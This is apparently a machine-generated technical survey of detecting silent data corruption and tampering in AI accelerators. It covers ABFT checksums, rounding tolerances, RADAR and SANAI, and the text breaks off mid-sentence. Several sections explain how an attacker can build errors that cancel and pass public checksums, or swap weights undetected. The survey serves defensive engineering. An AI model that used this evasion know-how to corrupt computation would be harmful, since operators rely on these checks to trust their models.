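# Runtime integrity checks for neural network computation: checksums, randomized verification and redundant execution

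## Faulty chips, tampered chips and runtime checks

Runtime integrity checks test a neural network's arithmetic for errors while the network trains or answers queries. They are needed because accelerators, chips built for the matrix arithmetic of neural networks (such as GPUs and Google's TPUs), occasionally return a wrong number without reporting an error. Engineers call this silent data corruption (SDC). Usually the cause is a defect that the manufacturer's tests missed, but researchers have also shown that someone with access to a chip's design or manufacture could deliberately make it produce wrong results. The checks range from a checksum on a single matrix product to rerunning all the work on another chip. A check that works well against defects can be useless against sabotage.

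### Matrix products

A neural network turns an input into an output through a sequence of layers, and most of the work in a layer is matrix multiplication. Let the rows of a matrix X be a batch of b inputs to the layer, with m numbers in each row, and let W, with m rows and n columns, hold the layer's adjustable parameters, or weights. The layer computes Y = XW, in which every entry is a sum of m products:

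y_ij = x_i1·w_1j + x_i2·w_2j + … + x_im·w_mj

It then applies a simple nonlinear function to each of the b·n entries of Y. The product takes b·m·n multiplications and about as many additions. In a large language model m is in the thousands, so the product accounts for nearly all of the arithmetic.

Training roughly triples this work. After the forward pass, a backward pass computes the gradient, which gives the rate at which the loss (the network's error) changes as each weight increases. If D holds the derivatives of the loss with respect to Y, the gradient for the weights is XᵀD, and the layer passes DWᵀ back to the previous layer. Each of these matrix products takes another b·m·n multiplications.

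Jouppi, Lakshmanamurthy and colleagues (2026), in *Google's Training Supercomputers from TPU v2 to Ironwood*, call the matrix multiply unit the computational heart of a TPU. In the 2017 chip it was a grid of 128 by 128 multipliers and adders. A separate vector unit handles the other operations, including activation functions, normalisation and the softmax that turns scores into probabilities. Altenbernd, Wiesner and Kao (2026), in *Exploring Silent Data Corruption as a Reliability Challenge in LLM Training*, cite a range of 42.8 to 96.6 percent for the share of running time that language models spend on matrix multiplication, depending on the workload. A check on matrix products alone may therefore cover almost all of a chip's running time or less than half of it.

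### How one wrong number spreads

No single chip can train a large model in reasonable time. In data-parallel training, many replicas of the model each process their own share of the data, then exchange gradients and all apply the same combined update. At Meta, Salpekar, Varma and colleagues (2026), in *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs*, describe replicas that each consist of thousands of GPUs. With R replicas the averaged gradient is

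g = (g_1 + g_2 + … + g_R) / R

and if a defective chip adds an error e to one of the terms, every replica's update contains e/R. The replicas still agree with one another perfectly. They are all wrong in the same way, so a comparison of their weights after the step reveals nothing.

Dividing by R doesn't help much, because e can be enormous. Accelerators commonly store numbers in bfloat16, a 16-bit format with one sign bit, eight exponent bits and seven fraction bits. Flipping a fraction bit changes a number by at most half its size, but flipping the highest exponent bit changes it by a factor of 2^128. Altenbernd and colleagues flipped chosen bits in the inputs to a GPU's matrix instructions while it trained small language models. Flips in the fraction or sign left the loss within its ordinary variation, and only exponent flips did measurable harm. Faults in the backward pass were far more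 damaging than faults in the forward pass. With a fault about once every hundred steps, a rate well above anything seen in production, a 60-million-parameter model had a loss of 3.61 instead of 3.50 after 10,000 steps. That gap is equivalent to losing 3,000 to 4,000 steps of training.

Meta (2025), writing about its own data centres, describes two ways such errors damage a run. Sometimes the corrupted value becomes "not a number" (NaN), a computer's code for an undefined result. Any sum that includes a NaN is itself NaN, so the whole cluster soon stops, and engineers have to find the source among thousands of machines. In other cases, a wrong gradient stays within a plausible range and is treated as correct. Training then appears to progress, sometimes for weeks or months, without improving the model.

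### Why error-correcting memory does not help

Some errors come from outside the chip. A particle of radiation can flip a bit, for example, and the same calculation comes out right a moment later. Error-correcting codes (ECC) have long protected memory against such transient faults. The memory system calculates a few extra bits from each block of data when writing it, stores them with the block, then recalculates and compares them when reading it. The common version corrects any single flipped bit and detects any two. *GPUThor* (2026), a study of attacks on GPU memory, explains that with three or more flips, ECC may "correct" the data to something wrong. The GPUs in that study store two bytes of code for every 32 bytes of data.

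ECC protects data from changes while it is in memory, but it can't detect a result that was wrong before it was stored. If a faulty multiplier computes 7 × 8 and gets 58, the memory system calculates a valid code for 58, stores both, and later confirms that 58 has not changed. Faults in arithmetic logic also often cause errors unlike the one or two bit flips that ECC is designed to handle. *The Anatomy of Silent Data Corruption* (2026) simulated faults in the logic gates of a production-class GPU for more than three million simulator hours. Single-bit flips made up a minority of the bit-flip errors, and some faults turned the result into zero, infinity or NaN.

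### Defective chips and how many there are

Unlike an error caused by a stray particle, an error caused by a physical defect will recur on the same chip. In *Silent Data Corruption by 10x Test Escapes Threatens Reliable Computing*, Mitra, Banerjee and colleagues (2025) estimate that about 5,000 in every million chips in Google's data centres left the factory with defects that testing missed, compared with the 100 to 500 the industry expects. About 1,000 in a million silently corrupt data. Meta also puts the rate at about one device in a thousand, compared with one in a million for the older radiation-type errors.

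The defect is permanent, but the symptoms come and go with voltage, temperature, clock frequency and the particular numbers in the calculation. Some chips start to fail only after months of use, and *LLM-PRISM* (2026) reports that the heavy load of language-model training can activate latent defects that factory stress tests would likely miss. *SDCs in the Wild* (Zheng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) found the same late onset in 23 defective GPUs from ByteDance's training clusters, where ECC also failed to detect the errors. Testing before deployment therefore finds only some of the defective chips. On one server platform at Google, a few days of tests after installation caught 12 percent of the defective machines that Google eventually found, and the rest went into service before they were caught.

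If one chip in a thousand is defective, a job on 32,000 accelerators would contain about 32 bad ones if nobody had weeded them out. Mitra and colleagues also measured how often accelerators already known to be defective produce wrong outputs in training. The median was 916,000 per billion hours of checking, or one in about six and a half weeks of continuous work. Thirty-two such chips would together produce one roughly every day and a half. This estimate is crude, since a median does not reflect the worst chips and many errors do no harm, but it is the right order of magnitude to explain what operators see.

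Meta's records for a recurring job on about 32,000 GPUs are the most detailed. Salpekar and colleagues list 678 unexpected interruptions, of which GPU memory caused the most (155). Numerical errors or silent corruption caused 37, or 5.5 percent. Engineers traced all 37 to seven host machines, in investigations that each took several hours to several days. In one case, 32 neighbouring parameters out of two trillion had suddenly jumped by more than ten million. An earlier Meta run on 16,000 GPUs had six interruptions from silent corruption in 54 days, about 1.4 percent of the total, though the newer category also includes NaN errors. The problem is not limited to one manufacturer. *Architecting for Hardware Diversity* (2026) lists silent corruption among the new failures Meta had to resolve on AMD's GPUs.

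Google estimated that silent corruption disturbed the training of its first Gemini models every week or two. For a later generation, it reported in *Gemini 2.5* (2025) that about 0.25 percent of training steps looked suspicious enough to repeat, and that 6 percent of those repeats revealed real hardware corruption. That is about one confirmed corruption in every 6,700 steps, with more than fifteen false alarms for each. All of these counts are lower bounds, because they include only errors whose effects were noticed.

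### Tampered chips

Unlike an accidental defect, a hardware trojan is malicious circuitry that someone adds to a chip during design, fabrication or packaging. Its designer decides when it acts (the trigger) and what it does (the payload). Warnecke, Speith and colleagues (2023), in *Evil from Within*, demonstrated one in a commercial accelerator design running a traffic-sign recogniser. The tampered accelerator read signs normally, but when a chosen pattern covering 6.25 percent of the image appeared on a stop sign, it reported a right-of-way sign. The trojan did not slow the chip. The model was unchanged outside the chip, so a cryptographic check of its files would pass, as would tests on images without the pattern.

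The attack is difficult because the attacker needs a way into the chip's supply chain and later access to the deployed device and its model. Warnecke and colleagues think states and multinational corporations could do this. *Attacking AI Accelerators by Leveraging Arithmetic Properties of Addition* (Heidary and Joardar, 2026) describes sabotage that needs no trigger. A malicious foundry or design supplier alters a chip so that it passes every factory test and then wears out early. After four simulated years, image-recognition networks on such hardware had lost 51 percent of their accuracy on average, and transformers, the type of network behind language models, had lost 14 percent. To the owner this would look like ordinary ageing, and the operator would count it among the defects in its statistics.

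A defect causes untargeted errors. Some hit exponent bits and ruin a training step, but most have no effect, and over time a monitor has a fair chance of detecting one. An attacker can choose an error that does damage on one input and has no visible effect on any other, and can also design it to evade the check. For example, if the check is that the entries of a matrix still add up to the same total, an attacker can defeat it by raising one entry by five and lowering another by five, which a random fault would hardly ever do.

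### What to ask of a check

Every check relies on a trusted checker that it does not itself test. This component compares two results and, in many methods, first draws random numbers. The checker can often share hardware with the calculation if the chip is merely defective, because a defect will seldom corrupt both in matching ways, but a tampered chip requires a separate checker. The data that the checker uses must also be trustworthy. The accelerator in *Evil from Within* in effect multiplies correctly by the wrong weights, so a checksum that the chip computed from the altered weights would match. Comparing them with weights held outside the chip reveals the change.

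Coverage depends on how much of a chip's running time is checked, as well as on which kinds of operation are. Mitra and colleagues recommend checking only a sample of the work, since defective chips repeat their errors and a monitor will eventually catch them. But at the median rate above, checking one percent of a chip's running time would take about twelve years to encounter one error, so light sampling finds the chips that err much more often than the median.

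A check adds arithmetic, 100 percent more for a complete second run, and false alarms take up further time. Rounding also complicates checking, because adding the same floating-point numbers in a different order can give slightly different sums. The operator must either enforce bitwise determinism, meaning identical outputs down to the last bit, or let the check accept small differences as ordinary rounding. Errors smaller than this tolerance pass, including any that an attacker deliberately keeps that small.

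Detecting an error is also only the first step in fixing it. Meta's seven bad hosts interrupted training dozens of times before engineers had identified them all. Some methods only detect that a result is wrong, others locate the chip or even the matrix entry at fault, and a few restore the correct value without a rerun. Rerunning the step on the same chip deals with a transient fault. A permanent defect may require a different chip, and a flaw shared by every chip of one make (a common-mode failure) may require a different make.

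Soundness error measures a check's strength against an attacker who knows the method. It is the probability that the check accepts a wrong result. For accidental faults, one can estimate this probability from the errors that defective chips tend to make. An attacker will choose the error that the check is least likely to catch, so any bound on the soundness error must rely on random choices that the checker makes and the attacker cannot predict.

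Jouppi and colleagues describe a circuit in Google's Ironwood TPU, introduced in 2025, that repeats randomly chosen vector unit operations on a neighbouring part of the same unit and compares the results. It does this in slots where the chip would otherwise sit idle, so it does not slow the chip down, and it has identified defective chips that every other screening method missed. It does not correct wrong results or cover the matrix unit. Ironwood has a self-test for the matrix unit, but that test runs prepared patterns and does not check the actual work. Because both runs and the comparison happen on one chip, anyone able to tamper with the arithmetic there could also tamper with the comparison.

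## Huang and Abraham's checksums for matrix multiplication

A checksum is the classic way to check a matrix product with little extra computation when chips may be faulty but have not been tampered with. Huang and Abraham (1984) devised it in *Algorithm-Based Fault Tolerance for Matrix Operations* for machines built from many cheap processors. Engineers could already protect such machines by running every computation on two or three processors and comparing the answers, but this doubled or tripled the hardware. Huang and Abraham instead attached totals to the matrices before multiplying them, so that a correct product includes its own totals. They called this algorithm-based fault tolerance (ABFT).

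### A worked example

Let A and B be n by n matrices with product C. The column checksum matrix of A is A with an extra row at the bottom, which holds the sum of each column. The row checksum matrix of B is B with an extra column on the right, which holds the sum of each row. A full checksum matrix has both, and its bottom right corner holds the total of all the entries. A column checksum matrix times a row checksum matrix always gives a full checksum matrix:

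```
  1   2                           19   22  |   41
  3   4    ×    5   6 | 11   =    43   50  |   93
 -------        7   8 | 15       -----------------
  4   6                           62   72  |  134
```

The chip computes the 41 as 1·11 + 2·15, without ever adding 19 and 22. It gets their sum anyway, because 1·(5+6) + 2·(7+8) regroups as (1·5 + 2·7) + (1·6 + 2·8). If e is a column of n ones, Be is the column of row sums of B, and the general rule is

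A(Be) = (AB)e = Ce

The bottom row follows in the same way from (eᵀA)B = eᵀC. The chip therefore computes each total twice, once through the multiplication and once by adding the finished entries of C.

Suppose a faulty multiplier returns 47 instead of 43. The second row now adds up to 97 against a checksum of 93, and the first column to 66 against 62. The other row and column still agree, so the wrong entry is where the second row and first column cross. Both totals are 4 too high, and subtracting 4 restores 43. In floating point it is safer to recompute the entry as 93 − 50, the row's checksum minus its other entry. If a flipped exponent bit had turned 43 into 10^30, rounding would lose the 50 when the row was added up, and subtracting the difference between the total and the checksum would leave zero or some other useless number.

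A fault can also corrupt a checksum. If the 93 comes out as 95, the second row fails its check and so does the checksum column, since 41 + 95 is not 134. That row and column intersect at the faulty checksum, so the data need no correction.

### How many errors it detects and corrects

Any two different full checksum matrices differ in at least four entries. Changing one entry makes its row and column totals wrong. Correcting them takes a second change in the same row and a third in the same column, but these make another column total and another row total wrong. Correcting those takes a fourth change at the remaining corner of the rectangle. The scheme therefore detects any one, two or three wrong entries. It can miss four if they form a rectangle and their errors cancel exactly in every row and column. An attacker could arrange this, for example by raising 19 and 50 by 5 and lowering 22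 and 43 by 5, which leaves every total the same.

Correction is guaranteed only when a single entry is wrong. If 19 and 50 are both 4 too high, both row sums and both column sums are 4 too high, and the same would happen if the errors were in 22 and 43, so the checksums can't distinguish the two cases. Xue, Liu and colleagues (2023) write in *ApproxABFT* that many implementations ignore such errors or recompute the entries. Their own scheme, for image-recognition networks, sets the suspect entries to zero, which introduces a small error but stops a large one from spreading.

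### Operation counts

The product of two n by n matrices takes about 2n³ operations. Summing A and B beforehand, computing the extra row and column, and summing C afterwards add about 8n² operations. The overhead is about 4/n, so it is 6.3 percent for 64 by 64 matrices and 0.1 percent for 4,096 by 4,096. In the 2 by 2 example, the check takes more than twice as much arithmetic as the product.

Detecting errors without correcting them takes less computation. The checker can leave the multiplication unchanged, compute Ce and A(Be) afterwards, and compare them row by row. Leaving the multiplication unchanged matters on GPUs because, as *Sketching the Error, Not the Product* (2026) points out, the multiplication routines are in closed vendor libraries that a fault-tolerance layer can't modify. If B holds the weights of a model used only for inference, the checker needs to compute Be only once.

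A one-sided check of this kind finds the row that contains an error but not the column. A second set of sums, with the entries weighted 1, 2, 3 and so on, identifies the column. For the row that came out as 47 and 50, the weighted sum is 1·47 + 2·50 = 147 instead of 143. The plain sum is also off by 4. Dividing the weighted sum's error by the plain sum's error gives 4/4 = 1, so the wrong entry is in the first column. For an error in the second column, the ratio would be 2. This version can repair one wrong entry in every row.

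The form of the check that needs the least computation compares a single number. *Arithmetic-Intensity-Guided Fault Tolerance for Neural Network Inference on GPUs* (2021) describes taking the dot product of the column sums of A and the row sums of B, then comparing the result with the sum of all entries of C. This is enough in exact arithmetic, but in floating point the rounding from summing millions of other entries hides the error. In *Calibrating the Checksum*, Khosla (2026) initially used this check on 4,096 by 4,096 matrices in bfloat16 and caught none of 1,800 flips in sign and fraction bits. When Khosla compared the totals row by row, the check caught 155 of 200 single sign flips.

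### Why correct sums disagree

The two ways of computing a checksum add numbers in different orders, so rounding makes their results differ slightly even on a perfect chip. With three significant digits, (100 + 0.4) + 0.4 gives 100, but 100 + (0.4 + 0.4) gives 101. Huang and Abraham wrote that the comparison needs a small tolerance but left the analysis aside. Choosing that tolerance has turned out to be the hard part, because one that is too tight triggers false alarms on healthy chips and one that is too loose misses real errors.

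The traditional answer comes from worst-case analysis. Turmon, Granat and colleagues, in *Tests and Tolerances for High-Performance Software-Implemented Fault Detection*, who wanted to catch radiation errors in spacecraft computers, start from the textbook bound for a product whose shared dimension is n:

rounding error ≤ n · u · ‖A‖ · ‖B‖

Here u is the gap between 1 and the next larger number in the format, and ‖A‖ is the largest sum of absolute values along any row of A. For n = 4,096, n·u is about 0.0005 in float32, the standard 32-bit format, and 32 in bfloat16, where u is 1/128. No entry of Ce can exceed ‖A‖·‖B‖, so the bfloat16 tolerance would be 32 times the largest possible checksum. The theorem behind the bound also requires n·u to be at most 0.01, so there is no valid bound for bfloat16 at this size.

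Even where the bound holds, it is far too loose to serve as the threshold, because it assumes all rounding errors add up, whereas in practice most cancel. Turmon and colleagues therefore use the bound only to see how rounding error scales with the size of the inputs, and base the threshold on the typical error.

### Tighter tolerances: A-ABFT and V-ABFT

Braun, Halder and Wunderlich (2014), in *A-ABFT*, treat each rounding error as a random quantity, add up the variances, and set the tolerance at three standard deviations of the total. To set this tolerance, the program uses the largest few values in each row and column to find an upper limit on the products it sums. For double-precision matrices of size 512, with entries between −1 and 1, the tolerance was about 750 times the average rounding error, compared with 38,000 times for a simplified worst-case analysis.

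Gao, Hua and Chen (2026), in *V-ABFT*, model the gap between the two checksum routes directly. Braun and colleagues' approach, when applied to checksums, bounds the two routes separately and adds the bounds, although some of the errors cancel. V-ABFT needs only the mean, maximum and minimum of each row, because the variance of a set of numbers is never more than (maximum − mean) × (mean − minimum). It multiplies the resulting estimate by a factor that the operator measures once for each type of chip. Gao and colleagues compared the two methods by dividing each tolerance by the gap that actually occurred:

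| Number format and matrix size | A-ABFT tolerance ÷ actual gap | V-ABFT tolerance ÷ actual gap |
|---|---|---|
| float64, 128 × 128 | 164 | 15 |
| float64, 2,048 × 2,048 | 161 | 7 |
| float32, 128 × 128 | 321 | 13 |
| float32, 2,048 × 2,048 | 322 | 7 |
| bfloat16, 128 × 128 | 300 | 48 |
| bfloat16, 2,048 × 2,048 | 4,233 | 158 |

Braun and colleagues reported higher A-ABFT ratios for float64 in 2014 than those given here because they divided by the average rounding error, which is a smaller number. In bfloat16, the format that matters most for training, even V-ABFT can miss errors up to 158 times the normal gap.

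Gao and colleagues then flipped single exponent bits in bfloat16 products. V-ABFT caught every flip in the four highest exponent bits and more than 99 percent in the next one, where a flip changes the number by a factor of 256. It missed at least 80 percent of flips in the lowest exponent bit, which double or halve the number. The check was weaker on larger matrices. At 4,096 by 4,096, with entries averaging close to zero, it missed every flip that changed a number by a factor of 16. Gao and colleagues did not test flips in the fraction bits.

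Checking is difficult partly because accelerators usually add up bfloat16 products in float32 and round only when they store the result. On an Nvidia H100, Gao and colleagues found that sums of stored bfloat16 results differed from the checksum by up to about 0.8 percent. A check that reads the sums before they are rounded can use a tolerance of about one part in a million, but it has to be built into the multiplication routine, as in ByteDance's AEGIS system.

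V-ABFT raised no false alarms in 100,000 trials per configuration, or in thousands of products with the weights of real models. But 100,000 trials are too few to rule out a false-alarm rate several times higher than one per million products. Even at one per million, 32,000 GPUs each computing a hundred products per training step would raise about three false alarms in every step.

Khosla chose a tolerance meant to give a false-alarm rate of one in a million. To find it, Khosla ran 20,000 fault-free bfloat16 products on a single GPU model, the Tesla T4, fitted a statistical distribution to the largest of their 80 million row discrepancies, and extrapolated from it. With this tolerance the check caught 304 of 400 single bit flips in the exponent, or 76 percent, short of the 90 percent target Khosla had set before collecting data. It caught 5 percent of single flips in the upper fraction bits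 and none of 600 samples with flips in the lowest fraction bits. The tolerance applies only to that GPU and software, and every other combination would need its own calibration.

Khosla also found that a naive comparison can miss the most blatant errors. A flipped exponent bit can make the checksum difference NaN, and a computer evaluates "NaN is greater than the tolerance" as false, so the check passes. An early version of Khosla's analysis made this mistake and understated the detection rate by up to 14 percentage points.

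### Faults that hit many entries

The 1984 scheme assumes that a fault spoils one entry, or at most a few. This was reasonable for a grid in which each processor computed a single entry of C. A GPU reuses the same circuits for thousands of entries, so one faulty circuit can spoil many of them. *The Anatomy of Silent Data Corruption* found that most bit-flip errors involve more than one bit, but this alone does not break the assumption. A checksum treats each entry as a single value, so an entry with five wrong bits still counts as one wrong entry.

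The number and position of the wrong values in the study are more of a problem. About 25,000 simulated faults caused silent corruption, with an average of 24,000 wrong values each. Faults in a processing block's control logic often corrupted 20 to 75 percent of that block's output. Faults in the arithmetic units corrupted fewer values, but at regular intervals, such as every sixteenth address. A defect that affected every sixteenth output would leave 256 wrong entries in a row of 4,096, and no version of the checksum described above can repair that. The practical response is to recompute the product on another chip.

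Detection holds up better with multiple errors, because extra errors give the check more chances to catch a fault. In Khosla's tests, the check caught 83 percent of samples with one flip in the upper exponent bits and all 200 samples with four.

Half of the wrong values in the GPU study were zeros, apparently because a control fault had stopped the calculation and left the memory in its initial state. The check would miss almost half of single wrong zeros in Khosla's matrices, where a correct entry is typically around 21 in size and the tolerance is about 13 per row. Dozens of wrong zeros in the same row would nearly always produce an error larger than the tolerance. But if a fault left the entire extended product at zero, including the checksums, the check would pass because the zeros would add up to the zero checksums. The checker can avoid this by computing A(Be) on another unit.

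In the GPU study, bit flips were least common in the exponent and most common in the low fraction bits, where checksums miss them. Khosla cites a test in which Ma and colleagues (2025) ran a float32 checksum on fifteen production machines known to corrupt data. The checksum flagged only one machine, and Ma and colleagues attributed the misses to errors small enough to fall within the rounding tolerance. The occasional fraction-bit flips in Altenbernd and colleagues' experiment were harmless, but a chip that gets thousands of entries slightly wrong in every product may do more damage.

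### Measured implementations

In practice the overhead is much larger than the operation count suggests. On an Nvidia K20C, Braun and colleagues' checked multiplication of 8,192 by 8,192 matrices ran 13.8 percent slower than an unprotected one, whereas the 4/n estimate is 0.05 percent. They attribute this to the checksum and tolerance calculations, which make poor use of the GPU's hardware. Twelve years later, on Huawei's Ascend 910B, Gao and colleagues measured an average overhead of 12 percent, of which less than 2 percent came from computing the tolerance.

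Building the sums into the chip nearly removes this overhead. In *A Novel Fault-Tolerant Architecture for Tiled Matrix Multiplication*, Bal, Mummidi and colleagues (2023) designed checksum circuits for a unit like the one behind Intel's Advanced Matrix Extensions (AMX), which multiplies small blocks of a matrix inside an ordinary processor. Intel has not published its design, so they simulated two plausible ones, each with 1,024 multipliers. A few dozen extra adders total the inputs as they enter and the outputs as they leave. Depending on the design, this added 1.5 or 1.8 percent to the area, 1.3 or 7.2 percent to the power, and one clock cycle to the original 129 or 320. In 1,000 simulated runs with a random bit flipped, the check caught every error and raised no false alarms. However, the runs used 8-bit integers, whose sums are exact, so the check needed no tolerance for rounding error.

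Abed, Bagbaba and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithm-based Fault Tolerance for RISC-V Vector Processors in Safety-critical AI Applications*, tested a software version in double precision on a simulated processor of the kind that might run a neural network in a car. For matrices from 30 by 30 to 60 by 60, the check added 21 to 60 percent to the running time on two cores and 26 to 95 percent on four, where the cores more often had to wait for the same memory. The overhead generally fell as the matrices grew. Based on the operation count, the overhead should have been 7 to 13 percent.

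Abed and colleagues then simulated every permanent fault that holds one signal in the adders and multipliers at 0 or 1. About 70 percent of these faults did not affect the result, mostly because they were in circuits for other number formats. The check detected 83 percent of the rest. Most of the faults it missed caused errors smaller than the tolerance, and if those count as harmless, the detection rate rises to 97.5 percent. The other missed faults came from a control signal that marks data as ready to use.

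## Checksums against an attacker who knows them

Huang and Abraham's checksums miss errors that cancel in every row and column, and an attacker who knows the method can choose from a very large number of such errors.

### The errors that a fixed checksum accepts

Take the 2 by 2 product from the worked example and add an error matrix E:

```
  19   22          1   −1          20   21
  43   50    +    −1    1    =     42   51
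```

Adding an error matrix E whose rows and columns each sum to zero leaves every row and column total unchanged. In exact arithmetic, adding a million times E would also pass the check, so the check doesn't limit how large the error can be.

The check compares the sums of the returned matrix, (C + E)e, with the checksum A(Be), which equals Ce. The difference is Ee, and for the columns it is eᵀE. The check therefore accepts exactly those errors for which

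Ee = 0 and eᵀE = 0

These conditions don't involve A, B or C, so an error that passes once passes for every product of that size, and the attacker doesn't need to know anything about the data.

To build an n by n error matrix E that passes the checksums, an attacker can fill the top left block of n − 1 rows and n − 1 columns with any numbers. The last column is then chosen so that each row sums to zero, and the last row so that each column does. For n = 4,096, the attacker can choose (n − 1)² = 16,769,025 of the 16,777,216 entries freely, and the checksums determine the other 8,191. The method works well against accidental errors because a randomly chosen E would almost never satisfy all 8,191 conditions, but its soundness error is 1 against an attacker who chooses E to satisfy them.

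More checksums narrow the choice a little. The schemes that Gao and colleagues describe combine two fixed vectors, one for the plain sums and one for the position-weighted sums. An error that passes both, on rows and columns alike, is

```
   1   −2    1
  −2    4   −2
   1   −2    1
```

The first row of the error matrix adds up to zero, and so does its weighted sum, 1·1 − 2·2 + 1·3. With s independent check vectors on each side, an attacker can still choose (n − s)² entries of an n by n error matrix freely. For a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix, two vectors on each side leave 99.9 percent of the entries free. The same limit applies to any linear check. *When Watchdog Meets Coding* (2009), on wireless nodes that monitor their neighbours for tampering, shows that m linear check symbols for a packet of n symbols leave a space of undetected errors with at least n − m dimensions. Detecting every possible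 error in the matrix would take n check vectors, and multiplying by n vectors is as much work as repeating the whole product.

The tolerance for rounding enlarges the set further, since the row and column sums of E then need only be small, not zero.

### Where the checker sits

The error E works because the check vectors are public. A chip that computes or compares its own checksums does not need E, because it can return any wrong matrix and report the sums of the wrong entries as the checksums. These weaknesses need separate fixes. Keeping the check vector secret does not help if the suspect chip has to read it to calculate the checksums, and moving the comparison to a trusted processor does not help if the chip can still choose an error that the public vectors miss.

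A suspect chip therefore needs an external checker that uses a vector e, which the chip cannot obtain before returning its answer. For a layer Y = XW, the checker needs the true inputs X, the result Y, and the checksums of the true weights, We, so that it can compare Ye with X(We). If the chip itself produced X in an earlier layer, the checker must already have verified that layer. The next layer must also use the same Y that the checker saw, since the chip could otherwise send the checker a correct copy and use a wrong one in later layers. With 4,096 inputs and 4,096 outputs, the check takes 4,096 multiplications per row of X, compared with 16.8 million for the product. The system must also move 8,192 numbers per row between the chip and the checker, which may use more resources than the arithmetic.

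The source of the checksums matters most when a chip silently swaps the weights, as the accelerator in *Evil from Within* in effect does. Let the second matrix of the worked example, with rows (5, 6) and (7, 8), hold the true weights, and suppose that the chip uses 9 in place of 8. It returns

```
  19   24
  43   54
```

whose rows add up to 43 and 97. If the chip calculates the weight checksums from what it loaded, it gets 11 and 16, then 1·11 + 2·16 = 43 and 3·11 + 4·16 = 97, and everything agrees. Checksums that someone computed elsewhere from the true weights are 11 and 15. They predict 41 and 93, which exposes the swap.

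*Not All Errors Are Equal* (2026) describes a checksum for language models that has this blind spot. It adds up the input activations and multiplies the total by W, using the weights loaded on the chip. That is reasonable for the accidental faults it addresses. To save time, the method protects only the layers where faults do the most harm, and it recovers most of the accuracy lost to faults. An attacker who knew which layers were protected would target the others.

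Even checksums computed outside the chip can miss swapped weights if the checksum vector is public. For example, replacing the weights (7, 8) with (8, 7) leaves the row sums at 11 and 15, and the product's rows still add up to 41 and 93, although all four of its entries are wrong. The checker needs both the true weights and a vector that the chip cannot predict.

### RADAR: secret signs and scattered groups

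Sometimes the accelerator can be trusted and only its memory is under attack. Rowhammer, for example, flips bits in a memory chip by repeatedly reading neighbouring rows. Against such attacks, the checker can sit on the accelerator, between memory and the arithmetic units, as long as the attacker can't reach it.

Li, Rakin and colleagues (2021) designed such a check, *RADAR*, for image-recognition networks with 8-bit weights. They studied an attack that uses the network's gradients to find the most harmful bits to flip. Ten flips cut the accuracy of ResNet-18, a network with about 12 million weights, from 69.8 percent to 0.18 percent on the ImageNet test. The attack flipped the top bit, which moves a weight by 128 in a range of −128 to 127, in 913 of 1,000 flips on ResNet-18 and in all 1,000 on the smaller ResNet-20.

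RADAR therefore needs only a very short checksum. It adds up a group of weights, between 64 and 1,024 of them in the ResNet-18 detection tests, and keeps two bits of the total M:

⌊M/128⌋ mod 2 and ⌊M/256⌋ mod 2

One top-bit flip changes M by 128, which always changes the bit on the left. Two flips in the same direction change M by 256, which changes the bit on the right. Two flips in opposite directions cancel, so neither bit changes. This canceling pair is the error E with a single row.

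To stop an attacker from choosing bit flips that cancel in a plain sum, Li and colleagues add or subtract each weight according to a secret 16-bit key that differs from layer to layer. These flips may now reinforce each other, and the attacker can't tell which will. But a given pair of top-bit flips in one group still cancels for half of all sign choices, so misses are unpredictable but not rare. The 16 key bits must also cover hundreds of weights. If the key simply repeats, two weights 16 places apart in a group always have the same sign, so opposite flips in them cancel whatever the key is.

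Interleaving forms each group from weights that are far apart in memory, which makes it harder to place two flips in one group. The spacing can also be secret. Interleaving helps even against an attacker who is unaware of the check, because it reduces how often a large group contains several of the most harmful bits, which are scattered through the network. On ResNet-20, in groups of 64 neighbouring weights, the check caught about seven flips in ten, and interleaving raised the figure. On ResNet-18 with interleaving, it caught 9.6 of ten on average. Li and colleagues also tested an attacker who adds ten extra flips in the opposite direction to cancel the first ten. Detection dropped sharply without interleaving but stayed near its usual level with it.

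When a group fails the check, RADAR sets all its weights to zero. This works because most weights are already close to zero and a flipped weight is very large. After ten flips, ResNet-18 recovers to above 69 percent accuracy according to the abstract, but the detailed results with interleaving range from 60.7 percent for groups of 512 to 66.3 percent for groups of 128. In a simulation of a small eight-core processor, the check added 0.58 percent to ResNet-18's running time, or 1.83 percent with interleaving, and the signatures took 5.6 kilobytes. A conventional cyclic redundancy check (CRC), a stronger fixed checksum, added almost 10 percent and needed 36.4 kilobytes.

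The two-bit signature is much less reliable at detecting flips below the top bit. Li and colleagues argue that an attacker needs about 30 flips of the second-highest bit to do as much damage as ten top-bit flips on ResNet-20, and that a third signature bit would detect these flips. Their scheme assumes that the attacker can't alter the on-chip memory, which holds the correct signatures and the key, so it doesn't protect against a tampered accelerator.

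### SANAI: check bits under a key

*SANAI* (Rahaman, Lobo and colleagues, 2026) also defends stored weights, but hides the check bits inside the weights, so they take no extra memory. Its hardware checker reads 16 weights of 8 bits at a time. The upper seven bits of each weight are data, 112 bits in all, and the checker reads 14 parity bits from the lowest bits of 14 of the weights. Each parity bit records whether a chosen set of data bits contains an odd number of ones. Overwriting a lowest bit changes a weight by at most one step, which had no measurable effect on accuracy.

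An attacker who can write to memory could change the weights and recalculate the parity to match. The checker therefore combines each parity bit with a bit from a secret stream using exclusive-or (⊕), which flips the parity bit if the secret bit is 1. The stream is generated from a seed fused into the chip.

Rahaman and colleagues built two versions and, for each of the eight bit positions, flipped one bit in each of 8,774 blocks. Design A is the checker just described. Design B gives each of the 16 weights a secret plus or minus sign and adds them up, much as RADAR does. It then divides the total by 64, rounds down, and records whether the result is odd or even.

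| Flipped bit | Change in the weight | Design A caught | Design B caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 (sign) | 128 | 100% | 0% |
| 6 | 64 | 100% | 100% |
| 5 | 32 | 100% | 50.4% |
| 4 | 16 | 100% | 23.4% |
| 3 | 8 | 100% | 11.3% |
| 2 | 4 | 100% | 6.1% |
| 1 | 2 | 100% | 2.9% |
| 0 | 1 | 100% | 1.4% |

Design B misses flips of the sign bit, the bit attackers prefer. Flipping it moves the total by two whole steps, which doesn't change its parity. The secret signs don't help, because −128 is also two steps. Doubling the step size fixes this but halves the detection rate for bits 5 and 6. Rahaman and colleagues chose Design A as the main version. On a small simulated accelerator, it added 0.41 percent to the chip area and 0.63 percent to the dynamic power, and caused no delay.

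Design A detects any one to four flips in a block. Beyond that it can fail, and the key doesn't change which patterns escape. Write x for the data bits, P(x) for their parity and z for the secret bits, so that memory holds x and P(x) ⊕ z. If an attacker flips the data bits d and also the parity bits P(d), memory holds

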